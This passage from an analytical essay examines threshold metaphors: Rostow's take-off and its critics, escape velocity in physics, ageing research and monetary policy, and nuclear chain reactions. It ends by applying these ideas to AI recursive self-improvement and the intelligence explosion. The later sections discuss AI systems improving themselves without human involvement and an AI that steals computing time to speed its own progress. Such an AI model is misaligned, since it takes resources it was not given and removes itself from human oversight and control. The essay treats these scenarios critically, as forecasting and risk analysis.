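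The calculation has a threshold at 3.5 per cent. Income per head falls if investment is below that level and rises if it is above, much as an aircraft rises when lift exceeds weight. An economy that invests 5 per cent has already crossed the threshold. There is no second threshold at 10 per cent, because each extra point of investment adds the same amount to growth. The threshold rises with population growth, and would be 5 per cent if the population grew by 1.43 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent.

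In the growth equation from the first section, with national output as A, c is the investment share divided by the capital-output ratio. Rostow's take-off doubles c from about 0.014 to 0.029 a year, while p stays at 1. Output therefore grows exponentially both before and after the take-off, but faster after it. Rostow called the result "compound interest" and did not predict a growth rate that keeps rising.

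### Kuznets looks for the jump

The International Economic Association held a conference on the theory at Konstanz in 1960. Simon Kuznets, who had done much to create modern national income statistics, was one of the theory's sharpest critics. In his conference paper, *Notes on the Take-Off* (Kuznets 1963), he regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from older kinds. He suggested several features himself, including a high and sustained rise in output per head, usually alongside rapid population growth, and a movement of workers into industry and towns. He held that a stage must have testable features that many countries share.

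Kuznets also found the boundaries between Rostow's stages blurred, and passages in Rostow's own work support this. In his 1959 article, Rostow lists a revolution in agriculture among the preconditions, while in his book he also makes it an essential condition of the take-off itself. He concedes in the book that Canada before the 1890s and Argentina before 1914 were investing more than 5 per cent of their income while still in the preconditions stage. Even with perfect figures, it would be hard to date the take-off of such a country.

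Long statistical records existed for only a few Western countries and Japan, and they seldom reached back to the supposed take-off. Kuznets therefore called his evidence inconclusive, but Deaver reports that he did not think it supported the stage as Rostow had described it. The investment shares he could find did not show the jump Rostow's theory required. He also doubted that a few extra percentage points of investment could explain the huge differences between rich and poor economies.

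India and China offer a later test, because Rostow dated their take-offs while they were supposedly under way. India's investment rate roughly doubled between the early 1950s and the late 1970s, yet output grew by only about 3.5 per cent a year and income per head by less than 1.5 per cent. Rostow had assumed a fixed capital-output ratio, but each rupee of investment produced less extra output than before. China suffered one of the worst famines in history between 1959 and 1961, and its long, rapid rise in income began only after the reforms of 1978. By the sixty-year rule, both countries should have reached maturity in the 2010s. China arguably did, since by then it could make almost anything it chose to, but it had not grown steadily since the 1950s.

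### Britain's gradual acceleration

Britain mattered most to the theory because it was the first case. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British growth that fitted Rostow's date well. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, recalls their finding that after 1785 output per head began to rise more than three times as fast as it had on average earlier in the century.

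Two economic historians then revised those estimates downwards. In 1982 C. Knick Harley argued that earlier researchers had given too much weight to the fastest-growing industries. Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most industries grew by between 40 and 200 per cent, so the total depended heavily on cotton's share of industry. One earlier index had assumed that industries without records grew at the average rate of those with records, which in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron. Harley estimated that industrial output grew by 1.5 to 1.7 per cent a year from 1770 to 1815 and by about 3 per cent from 1815 to 1841. National income per head grew by only 0.33 per cent a year in the first period and 0.86 per cent in the second.

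Nicholas Crafts published his own estimates for the whole economy in 1985. Wrigley gives his rates for output per head:

| Period | Growth of output per head, per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1700–60 | 0.31% |
| 1760–80 | 0.01% |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35% |
| 1801–31 | 0.52% |

The years of Rostow's take-off fall almost entirely in the third row, where growth is barely faster than in the first half of the century. At 0.35 per cent a year, income per head takes about 200 years to double. Deane and Cole's figures imply that income per head rose by 87 per cent between 1760 and 1831. Using Crafts's figures, Wrigley puts the rise at 29 per cent, and compounding the rounded rates in the table gives slightly less.

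Estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century hardly changed, so slower growth means Britain must have started out richer. National output in 1760 would have been about 60 per cent larger than Deane and Cole estimated. Wrigley concludes that Britain had pulled ahead of its neighbours well before the factories arrived.

Growth in total output did speed up, from 0.69 per cent a year in 1700–60 to 1.32 per cent in 1780–1801, but population growth, which acts as added weight in the take-off analogy, absorbed nearly all of the increase. If Rostow's ratio of 3.5 applied, Britain had to invest about 1.3 per cent of its income to keep pace with its population in the first period, and about 3.4 per cent in the second. By that standard, keeping income per head from falling was an achievement. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, similarly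 suggests that slow wage growth may count as a good outcome given the surge in population. His survey of the research finds a gradual acceleration in productivity rather than a take-off.

The Netherlands had many of the features that Rostow lists as preconditions. By the 1670s only about 40 per cent of Dutch workers were in agriculture, a share that England reached around 1800. About a third of the Dutch population lived in towns of at least 5,000 people in 1700, more than in England a century later. But the Dutch economy stood still in the eighteenth century and the urban share fell, so preconditions that look complete in hindsight for Britain did not lead to a take-off in the Netherlands.

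"Take-off" describes some of the later industrialisers better than it describes Britain. Crafts estimated that continental countries took about a third as long as Britain to raise average income from $400 to $550 in 1970 dollars. This may be because they could buy or copy machines that British engineers had spent decades developing.

### Leading sectors and national totals

Rostow had an answer to such evidence. The 1959 article defines take-off as rapid growth in a limited group of sectors and treats investment of 10 per cent as one result of that growth. He called the investment definition "essentially tautological", since an economy that has achieved sustained growth will be investing enough to sustain it. In a later essay, *Development: The Political Economy of the Marshallian Long Period*, Rostow (1984) wished he had stressed this from the start. He repeated what he had told the Konstanz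 critics, that higher investment is at least as much a result of earlier growth in particular sectors as a cause of growth.

A sector can take off without the economy appearing to. Suppose a new industry makes up 2 per cent of national output and grows by 7 per cent a year, about as fast as British cotton between 1770 and 1815, while everything else grows by 0.3 per cent. National output at first grows by 0.43 per cent a year. The rate reaches only 0.76 per cent after twenty years, and 1.7 per cent after forty, when the new industry makes up about a fifth of the economy. A statistician with patchy records might not detect any change in national growth for a generation, even though a mill owner would see a boom. The economic historian Joel Mokyr made the general point in 1999 that a very sudden acceleration is impossible in a country whose structure changes as it grows.

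So slow national growth counts heavily against the version of the theory with a jump in investment and income per head within two decades, but it does not refute the version based on leading sectors. Albert Fishlow complained in a 1965 review that Rostow moved between these two versions without connecting them. According to Deaver's summary, Fishlow concluded that the national version had fared badly but the sectoral one offered real insights. Fishlow also corrected one of the sectoral version's main examples. American locomotive makers mostly grew out of machinery firms that already served textile mills and steamboats, so the railways did not create that industry from nothing.

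Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson also challenged the gradualist figures in 1992, arguing that Crafts and Harley had measured the parts of the economy that were easy to measure. Their estimates left out fast-changing trades such as glass, pottery and chemicals, assumed that services grew no faster than industry, and missed improvements in quality and the work of small firms that kept few records. Berg and Hudson thought these problems all lowered the estimates. They also pointed to Crafts's comparison of industrial output in seven European countries, in which only Britain and Hungary showed a prolonged rise in the trend rate of growth. Germany and Russia plainly industrialised, so either the figures are poor or national growth trends are a poor way to identify an industrial revolution.

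In 1997 Peter Temin used evidence from trade to suggest that improvement was widespread in British industry. If only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have exported their products and imported most other manufactures, but it also exported pottery, silverware, soap, stationery and much else. Crafts and Harley replied with a trade model in which a growing population and limited farmland forced Britain to import food, which it paid for with a broad range of exports. In their model, Britain could export many kinds of goods even if only a few industries had progressed.

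Later research revised the estimates a little in the critics' favour. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2014) accepted new evidence that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. This implies that fewer workers joined industry during the period, so output per industrial worker grew faster than estimated in the 1980s. It still grew more slowly than earlier writers had claimed, and Crafts judged that his and Harley's picture of the whole economy remained basically intact. The objection about unmeasured sectors is harder to answer, because small firms never kept the necessary records. But those sectors would have to have grown very fast to produce a jump on the scale that Rostow described.

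The sectoral version survives the British evidence partly because it makes weaker claims. At Konstanz the economist Robert Solow asked Rostow to state the rules of behaviour, the parameters and the initial conditions for a take-off. Rostow answered that "in one sense" the problem might have no solution. He then named two requirements: a minimum stock of transport and similar infrastructure, and business leaders who put new methods to use. He gave no figure for either, whereas a pilot can look up an aircraft's take-off speed before departure.

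Rostow's definition also makes a take-off hard to recognise while it is happening. He wrote in 1959 that a take-off differs from earlier industrial surges in that it sustains itself instead of dying out. He allowed about two decades because identifying a take-off requires evidence that the economy can absorb shocks and start growing again. An observer who saw cotton output soaring in 1790 could not have applied that test, and the growth might have been either the start of lasting expansion or the steep part of a single industry's S-curve.

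Bourguignon and Platteau (2026), in *What we have learned since Rostow*, ask whether Rostow's prerequisites come before development or emerge during it, and whether countries can go backwards as well as forwards. They find that much of the progress in development economics since Rostow has come from studying incremental changes and how these interact with abrupt shifts. Researchers have also examined why political conflict stalls reform. In such work, an economy can go through an abrupt shift, perhaps more than once, and the effects may not last.

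### What the aircraft added

Rostow did not work out the image in much detail. In the book's chapter on *The Take-Off* he calls economic growth an "essentially biological field", and he repeatedly uses the phrase "compound interest". Other economists developed the comparison with an aircraft. Paul Samuelson's textbook compared the take-off to the critical speed an aeroplane must reach before it can leave the ground. Kuznets described a sequence of checking and fuelling, a short burst of acceleration, and then self-sustained flight by an aeroplane "or a glider".

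The image of take-off implied a single threshold, but Rostow's arithmetic did not produce one at an investment rate of 10 per cent, and Kuznets could not find one in the investment records. Later writers on AI used "takeoff" for a different process but kept the implication of one decisive moment. The image also presented centuries of varied history as a runway, a period of preparation with a known purpose and an end. This had practical consequences in the 1950s, when Rostow and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were pressing for more American foreign aid. If poor countries were on a runway, they would one day be able to grow without cheap loans, and aid could then stop. Rostow later recalled that President Kennedy adopted their case for larger aid in 1961.

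The metaphor also implied that the economy would stay aloft. An aircraft stays up only while its engines run, and Rostow's theory is closer to this than the phrase "self-sustained" suggests. He expected every leading sector to slow down eventually, as cotton and railways did, so lasting growth depended on bringing in new industries before the old ones faded. Kuznets's glider fits this theory badly, because a glider has no engine and sinks through the air once the tow rope is off. Rostow later used an analogy unrelated to flight, writing that economies overshoot and undershoot their best path "like a drunk going home from the local pub on Saturday night".

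## Escape velocity in medicine, economics and AI

Unlike an aircraft, which has to keep its engines running to stay up, a body that leaves the Earth fast enough needs no engine afterwards. The phrase "escape velocity" therefore appeals to people who expect a process to continue without outside help. Ageing researchers and central bankers have used the term itself, while AI companies make the same kind of claim, mostly in other words.

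### What happens at 11.2 kilometres a second

Suppose a body of mass m leaves a planet of mass M at speed v, starting at distance r from the planet's centre, and only the planet's gravity acts on it. Its kinetic energy is ½mv². Moving it infinitely far away takes an amount of energy equal to GMm/r, where G is the gravitational constant. The body just gets away if it starts with exactly that much:

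½mv² = GMm/r, and therefore v = √(2GM/r)

Escape velocity doesn't depend on a body's mass, so a pebble and a rocket need the same speed. At the Earth's surface, it would be 11.2 km/s, or about 40,000 km/h, if there were no air. The energy needed to escape is finite only because gravity weakens with the square of distance. If gravity were as strong at every height as it is on the ground, no speed would be enough, and a body thrown upwards at 11.2 km/s would stop about 6,400 km up and fall back.

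Escape velocity is a true threshold, but a body moving just below it behaves for a long time like one moving just above it. A body thrown straight up at a fraction x of escape velocity rises x²/(1 − x²) Earth radii above the surface.

| Launch speed, as a share of escape velocity | Greatest height |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2,100 km |
| 90% | 27,000 km |
| 99% | 314,000 km |
| 100% | no limit |

At 99 per cent the body gets about four-fifths of the way to the Moon before it turns round.

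People who borrow the term tend to miss that a body launched at escape velocity keeps slowing down for ever. At four times its starting distance from the Earth's centre it moves at half its starting speed, and at 100 times its starting distance it moves at a tenth. Its speed obeys the same equation as the fall of Henry Adams's comet, but with the opposite sign. If A in the growth equation is the body's distance from the Earth's centre, the growth exponent p is −1/2, so each doubling of the distance takes 2.8 times as long as the one before. A body launched at 11.6 km/s instead of 11.2 also keeps slowing down, but its speed approaches 3 km/s instead of zero.

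A craft whose engine keeps running can also escape the Earth at any speed. Suppose a pilot climbs at a steady 1 km/s. After nine days the craft is about 800,000 km from the Earth's centre. Ignoring the Moon and the sun, escape velocity at that distance is only 1 km/s, so the pilot can switch off the engine and still escape. Escape velocity is therefore the speed a craft needs to escape without further support from its engine, not the minimum speed for a craft that still has that support.

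### Adding more than a year per year

David Gobel, an American entrepreneur who co-founded the Methuselah Foundation to support research on ageing, was one of the first people to promote the idea of longevity escape velocity. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey later named it "actuarial escape velocity" in *Escape Velocity* (2004). The same year, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage*, which advised middle-aged readers to live long enough to benefit from later, better treatments.

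Escape velocity in medicine concerns remaining life expectancy, the average number of years that people of a given age have left. Suppose a person has 20 years left. If medicine adds 0.2 years of life expectancy for every year that passes, the person loses 0.8 years each year and lives another 25 years. If medicine adds 0.9 years, the person lives another 200. If it adds exactly 1 year, the person always has 20 years left. If it adds 1.1 years, the remaining time grows to 21 years after a decade.

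This resembles the table of heights. In both cases the reach grows slowly at first, then steeply as the rate nears the threshold, and has no limit at the threshold itself. The threshold is also well defined, because it is a ratio of years to years and so equals 1 whether time is measured in months or centuries. The square roots that Adams used to date the end of thought change with the unit of time.

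Life expectancy is an average, however, and individual lifespans vary around it, so de Grey stated the condition in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying in the coming year is about 10 per cent higher for each extra year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year, the two changes would roughly cancel, and people's risk would stay level as they grew older. They would still die of accidents and remaining diseases. Someone with a constant risk of 2 per cent a year would have about 50 years left on average, whether they were 60 or 600.

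De Grey thought this threshold was closer than it looked. A first generation of therapies that lengthened healthy life by 30 per cent would give its users about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop the next generation of therapies. He wrote that if death rates fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. People who received the first therapies just in time to benefit would live perhaps only 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, because they would already be frail.

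De Grey compares an ageing person to someone who has jumped off a cliff and has a jet to push them upwards. The threshold is a thrust equal to the jumper's weight, and the jumper falls again as soon as the jet stops. Similarly, if research into his therapies stopped, people would reach ages at which new kinds of damage appeared and nobody had a treatment. De Grey expects research to remain "intense forever thereafter". Past longevity escape velocity, people could therefore live indefinitely as long as research continued, whereas a rocket at escape velocity needs no more thrust.

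### How fast life expectancy is rising

*Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a 2022 article on extending the human lifespan, reports that American life expectancy at birth rose from about 45 years in 1900 to over 77. That is an average gain of roughly three months a year. The article puts the annual increase at about 0.3 per cent fifty years ago and about 0.05 per cent recently, which works out at eleven weeks a year then and two weeks a year now. Drug overdoses and the Covid-19 pandemic lowered the recent figures, which therefore understate medical progress.

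The long-run rise in life expectancy at birth also overstates progress toward de Grey's threshold, because much of the early gain came from saving infants and children. Gains among older people matter more. An American aged 65 could expect to live about 14 more years in 1950 and about 19.5 in 2023. That is an increase of 0.08 years per year, less than a tenth of what the threshold requires.

Other rich countries show a similar slowdown. In a 2024 study in *Nature Aging*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy slowed between 1990 and 2019 across the countries with the longest-lived populations, together with Hong Kong and the United States. They judged that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men were likely to reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing itself.

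De Grey could accept all of this, because his case never rested on the trend. He argued that existing medicine treats the consequences of ageing, and that repairing seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage would have a much larger effect. His predictions are a better test of that argument than the trend is. In 2004 he saw a high probability that within ten years, given about $100 million a year, researchers could treble the remaining lifespan of mice that were already two-thirds of the way through a normal life. No laboratory had done so by 2014, and none seems to have done so since. De Grey can reply that the money never came on that scale, but then the prediction doesn't support his theory either.

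He was more cautious about humans, and thought effective therapies were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. Kurzweil told the *Guardian* in June 2024 that he expected longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s. For him to be right, annual gains in life expectancy at 65 would have to rise more than tenfold in under a decade.

The threshold matters to people personally because they could die a few years before medicine reaches it. A 2025 essay, *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, interprets this way of thinking as an attempt to synchronise one's life with medical progress. Kurzweil takes large numbers of pills to improve his chances of living until the next stage of treatment. The essay cites Steve Jobs as an example of someone who died too soon to benefit.

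### Recovery without stimulus

After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks cut interest rates almost to zero and bought bonds on a large scale, while governments spent more. They needed to know when the economy could manage without this help. Larry Summers, President Obama's chief economic adviser, described the goal as escape velocity. ICIS, a publisher covering the chemical industry, pictured his version as a three-stage rocket in which government spending first stops the downturn from getting worse, then companies rebuild their inventories, and finally consumers regain the confidence to spend. The rocket still has an engine running in the last stage, but consumers provide the thrust instead of the government.

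Charles Evans, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used the phrase repeatedly about the American economy. In an October 2011 speech published by ForexLive (2011), he said that the economy had not yet reached escape velocity, which he linked to "stronger, self-sustaining growth". That December, in the Chicago Fed's *A Risk Management Approach to Monetary Policy* (2011), he did not expect it to do so soon without new policies. Federal Reserve policymakers' latest growth forecast for 2011 was a percentage point lower than in June, and their forecast for 2012 had fallen from 3.5 to 2.75 per cent.

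By February 2013 Evans was more hopeful, and in the Chicago Fed's *Economic Conditions and Conditionality* (2013) he expected the economy to reach escape velocity by 2014. The Federal Reserve was then buying $85 billion of bonds a month and had promised to continue until the job market improved substantially. Evans took substantial improvement to mean about 200,000 new jobs a month for six months, along with output growing faster than its long-run potential.

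| | Evans's forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of output in 2014 | 3.5 to 4% | about 2.5% |
| Unemployment at the end of 2014 | about 7% | 5.6% |
| Unemployment reaches 6.5% | mid-2015 | April 2014 |

Employment recovered sooner than he expected, but output grew more slowly. The Federal Reserve stopped adding to its bond holdings in October 2014, began raising interest rates in December 2015, and had them above 2 per cent by the end of 2018. The economy kept growing until the pandemic. This is reasonably close to switching off the engine and watching what happens, although rates stayed low by historical standards and the Federal Reserve cut them three times in 2019.

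In August 2013 Mark Carney, the new governor of the Bank of England, said that Britain was not yet at escape velocity (City AM, *Bank governor Carney says we're not at escape velocity*). In *The spirit of the season*, Carney (2013) wrote that in four of the previous five years, policymakers, investors and economists had ended a disappointing year by predicting a better one. He thought the prediction might finally be right.

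The following month, at a lunch for business leaders in Davos, Carney (2014) explained the physics and then the economic equivalent, which an economy reaches when it has enough momentum to escape the "headwinds" that follow a financial crisis. He wanted sustained growth, better-balanced demand and a recovery in the economy's capacity to produce, not just a few good quarters driven by household spending. In May, ForexLive's *Carney* (2014) reported that he was still waiting for wages and productivity to pick up.

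These are sensible conditions, but apart from growth in wages and productivity they are hard to measure, and Carney gave no values at which they would be met. The analogy also confused the physics, because a headwind resists a moving body at any speed and, unlike gravity, does not have to weaken as the body moves away. Carney also said that interest rates would rise only gradually, on a path consistent with escape velocity. This implied that the economy still needed support, whereas a body at escape velocity needs no further thrust.

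The Bank's main interest rate was 0.5 per cent when he spoke in Davos. The Bank cut it to 0.25 per cent in August 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union, and returned it to 0.5 per cent in November 2017, so the rate was no higher nearly four years after the speech. Productivity growth remained weak throughout. Britain's recovery had been the slowest in modern history, slower even than the one after the Great Depression, according to Weatherbys' *The UK economy post crisis*, which relays a February 2016 speech by the Bank's deputy governor Jon Cunliffe.

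*The “Subpar” Recovery* (2015) argued that growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and that policymakers kept trying to reach escape velocity because they misjudged what a normal recovery looked like. If this was right, Evans and Carney had combined the hope that growth would continue without stimulus with the separate hope that it would return to its old pace. The American evidence partly supports the first hope. The physics does not support the second, since a body that has escaped is moving more slowly than when it left.

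### AI progress without human researchers

In AI, the equivalent of switching off the engine would be for human researchers to stop work while progress continued. Companies and commentators usually call this recursive self-improvement. In December 2025, OpenAI said it could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that warning and a stronger statement from Anthropic, that each version of its Claude model might one day build the next "without human involvement". The statement comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which adds that such systems would make it more important to secure and monitor models and to shape their behaviour.

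Anthropic gave no date beyond "the near future", but its co-founder Jack Clark did. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that he sees a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. People could check whether his forecast came true, at least if a company let them observe its work.

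But Clark's condition corresponds to switching off the engine, not to reaching escape velocity. A thrown stone also flies without further help, and it almost always comes down. Similarly, an AI system might build its successor alone, and that successor might build a slightly better one, until the improvements ran out. Demonstrating escape velocity would require showing that each generation makes enough progress for the next to continue, however many generations follow.

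Vague definitions add to the confusion. Some AI companies count any contribution by AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for full autonomy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). On the broad definition, AI has already crossed the threshold. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that researchers had for years used one generation of models to help write code for the next. Anthropic's claim in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development refers to work under human supervision. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the testing organisation METR, with its stated uncertainty, that AI assistance caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. That estimate also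 concerns researchers who use AI, and does not show what the AI would achieve without them.

Others are sceptical of recursive self-improvement, including Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI tools are making AI research much easier and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but denies that this leads to runaway progress. His title suggests a loop that loses something on each pass. Escape velocity would then be the point at which each pass gains at least as much as it loses.

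An outside observer might not notice when AI passed such a point. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, compares the public to a bystander who sees one car go by at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. Both look very fast to the bystander, who misses a difference that is huge for the drivers. Escape velocity is similarly hard to observe. As the table of heights shows, launches at 99 and 100 per cent of escape velocity look alike until the slower body begins to fall.

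It also matters which kinds of human support the claim covers. Besides doing research, people build data centres, make chips, generate electricity and pay for all of it. The Hindustan Times article gives a more mundane example, the negotiations needed to acquire a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. An AI system that did all the research would still depend on people for these things, so "escape velocity" would mean only that it no longer needed the thrust from human researchers.

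Another weakness of the analogy is that it assumes resistance falls as progress continues. A launched body can coast away because gravity weakens as it climbs. Research often becomes harder as people use up the easier ideas, as if gravity grew stronger with height. In that case no single push is enough, and progress needs an engine that keeps growing more powerful. Better AI might be that engine, since it could do more research than the AI before it, but progress would then be powered flight rather than coasting.

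Most people who expect AI to improve itself expect its proportional growth to speed up, or at least hold steady, once human researchers are no longer needed. If the technology's level A grows at a rate proportional to A^φ, this requires an exponent φ of at least 1. For a body coasting at exactly escape velocity, with A as its distance, the exponent is −1/2. A company could test which description is closer by giving a model a fixed supply of chips, keeping human researchers out for several generations, and comparing the gains. If the gains shrank towards zero and their total approached a ceiling, the process would have fallen short of escape velocity. If they shrank so slowly that their total had no limit, it would have reached escape velocity in the physicist's sense, even though progress was still slowing down. The result would look like the explosion that many of these people predict only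 if the gains grew or arrived at ever shorter intervals.

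## Explosions and nuclear chain reactions

Whether each generation of AI improves by more than the last is a separate question from how quickly the generations follow one another. Nuclear physics has an analogous quantity for each. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes, and the generation time is the average time between a fission and the ones it causes.

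If k is 0.5, one fission causes half a fission on average, which causes a quarter of a fission, and so on. Counting the original fission, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If each fission causes k further fissions on average, a chain that starts with one fission averages 2 fissions in total when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Every chain dies out when k is below 1, though it may be long. At exactly 1 the reaction holds steady on average, and above 1 it grows until the fuel runs low or its arrangement changes.

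### Fermi's pile

The first reactor to cross this threshold was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942. Yudkowsky (2013) retells the story in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so his team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, while adding layer 57. On December 2 they slowly pulled a rod out.

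After each six-inch pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Stray neutrons kept starting new chains, and each chain ended after about 1/(1 − k) fissions, so a higher k gave a higher but still steady level. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered a twelve-inch pull and predicted that this time the trace on the recorder would keep climbing. The level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

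By then k was 1.0006, so one doubling took about 1,155 generations. At two minutes per doubling, the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at once and, in a graphite pile, cause the next fission within roughly a thousandth of a second. About 0.6 per cent come out later, typically after several seconds, when the fragments of the nucleus decay. These delayed neutrons make the average generation about a hundred times longer.

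The delayed neutrons also made the pile controllable. Counting only prompt neutrons, which are released at once, k was 0.9946, and each chain would have ended after about 185 fissions. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. Yudkowsky estimates that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the reaction level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A generation time of a thousandth of a second gives a doubling time nearer to one second, but even at that rate the level would increase a billionfold in about 35 seconds. When k for all neutrons is between 1 and about 1.006, the reaction in a reactor of this kind grows slowly enough for operators to move the rods.

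If k and the generation time T are fixed, a chain reaction follows the growth equation with p = 1 and c = (ln k)/T. Its doubling time is T × (ln 2)/(ln k). Yudkowsky puts k in a nuclear explosion at around 2.3. An epidemic in which each patient infects 2.3 others has the same k.

| Chain | k | Generation time | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermi's pile | 1.0006 | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes |
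| The same k from prompt neutrons alone | 1.0006 | 0.001 seconds | about 1 second |
| Fission bomb | 2.3 | 10 billionths of a second | 8 billionths of a second |
| Epidemic | 2.3 | 5 days | 4 days |

A nuclear explosion is therefore ordinary exponential growth with an extremely short doubling time. With the values in the table, splitting a kilogram of uranium takes about 67 generations, which take less than a millionth of a second in total, and the last five release 98 per cent of the energy. The heat then drives the core apart, more neutrons escape, and k falls below 1. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium and split less than 1 kg of it before k fell below 1.

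### Turing and Good

Eight years after Fermi's experiment, Turing (1950) compared minds to nuclear piles in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his paper on whether machines can think. He was answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do, which he took from Ada Lovelace's writing in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's design for a calculating engine. On that view, a machine given an idea would respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared such a machine to a pile below critical size, in which a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance may grow until it destroys the pile.

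Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion were supercritical and might respond with a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but did not claim to have shown this. He described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

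The analogy preserves the key quantity, the average number of ideas each idea causes, though no existing instrument can count ideas. It also describes a chain of thoughts inside one mind, which does not necessarily make that mind more capable. Turing came closer to the later debate when he proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. He expected an experimenter to improve such a machine faster than evolution could, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it.

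In his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

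Good's premises give some reason to expect a better machine but do not establish how much better it would be. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. This thesis holds that, among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

Suppose the first machine scores 10 points more than its designers on some scale, and each later gain is k times the one before. If k is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If k is 1, every machine adds another 10 points. If k is 1.5, the gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and so on. Each machine designs a better one in all three cases, as Good expected, but the gains grow only in the third.

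Like the growth exponent, this k depends on the scale used to score the machines, a problem physicists avoid because they can count neutrons. Machines that score 1, 2, 4 and 8 have a k of 2, but the same machines have a k of 1 on a logarithmic scale.

### A smooth rise in k

Yudkowsky had already applied Fermi's pile to AI in a 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He imagined that each self-improvement triggers further ones. Improvements die out if that number averages 0.9994 but keep multiplying if it averages 1.0006, even though the two averages are almost equal. Fermi's team had added bricks steadily and k had risen smoothly, but the pile still went from a reaction that died out to one that sustained itself. An AI's intelligence might also rise smoothly until self-improvement produced a huge leap.

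Yudkowsky's 2013 report warns that someone who had merely extended the graph of Fermi's neutron level, or piled on bricks to see what would happen, could have caused a disaster in Chicago. Fermi avoided one because he understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate k, the neutron multiplication factor. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has a comparable understanding of how difficult it is to improve a general AI.

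The pile is good evidence that smooth changes can cross a threshold, but weaker evidence for a sudden leap, because one minute after the crossing the neutron level had risen by only about 40 per cent. The team could also see the threshold coming. The steady neutron level is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so its reciprocal falls to zero as k approaches 1, and the physicists plotted a measurement of this kind as they added layers. An AI company might have some warning too. If k were 0.9, each improvement by a human researcher would lead to ten improvements in all, so AI could make research far more productive before the loop could sustain itself. The company would still need to measure k to know how close it was to the threshold.

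Yudkowsky did not intend the pile as an argument by analogy. In the 2013 report he uses k to set out three views that people might hold about AI:

- With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Equal gains in performance require exponentially more computing power, so reinvesting them soon yields almost nothing. Suppose 100 units of work bring a return equal to their natural logarithm, 4.61. Adding that return to the original work raises it only to 4.65, and the next round changes it by less than 0.001.
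- With k slightly above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and any single AI would contribute little compared with billions of people. AI therefore raises the growth rate gradually.
- With k well above 1 for prompt neutrons alone, there is an "intelligence explosion". Human ancestors became much more intelligent without needing ever longer periods of evolution, and people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains. An AI could do so.

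Yudkowsky loosely attributes the combustion view to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued against him about takeoff speed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

The distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons is the most useful part of this scheme. An AI that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers, can quickly use its gains to make further improvements. If it needs better chips, it has to wait for people to design them and build factories. If software improvements alone gave a k below 1, and new chips brought the total above 1, AI progress would resemble Fermi's pile, and the chip factories would limit its speed.

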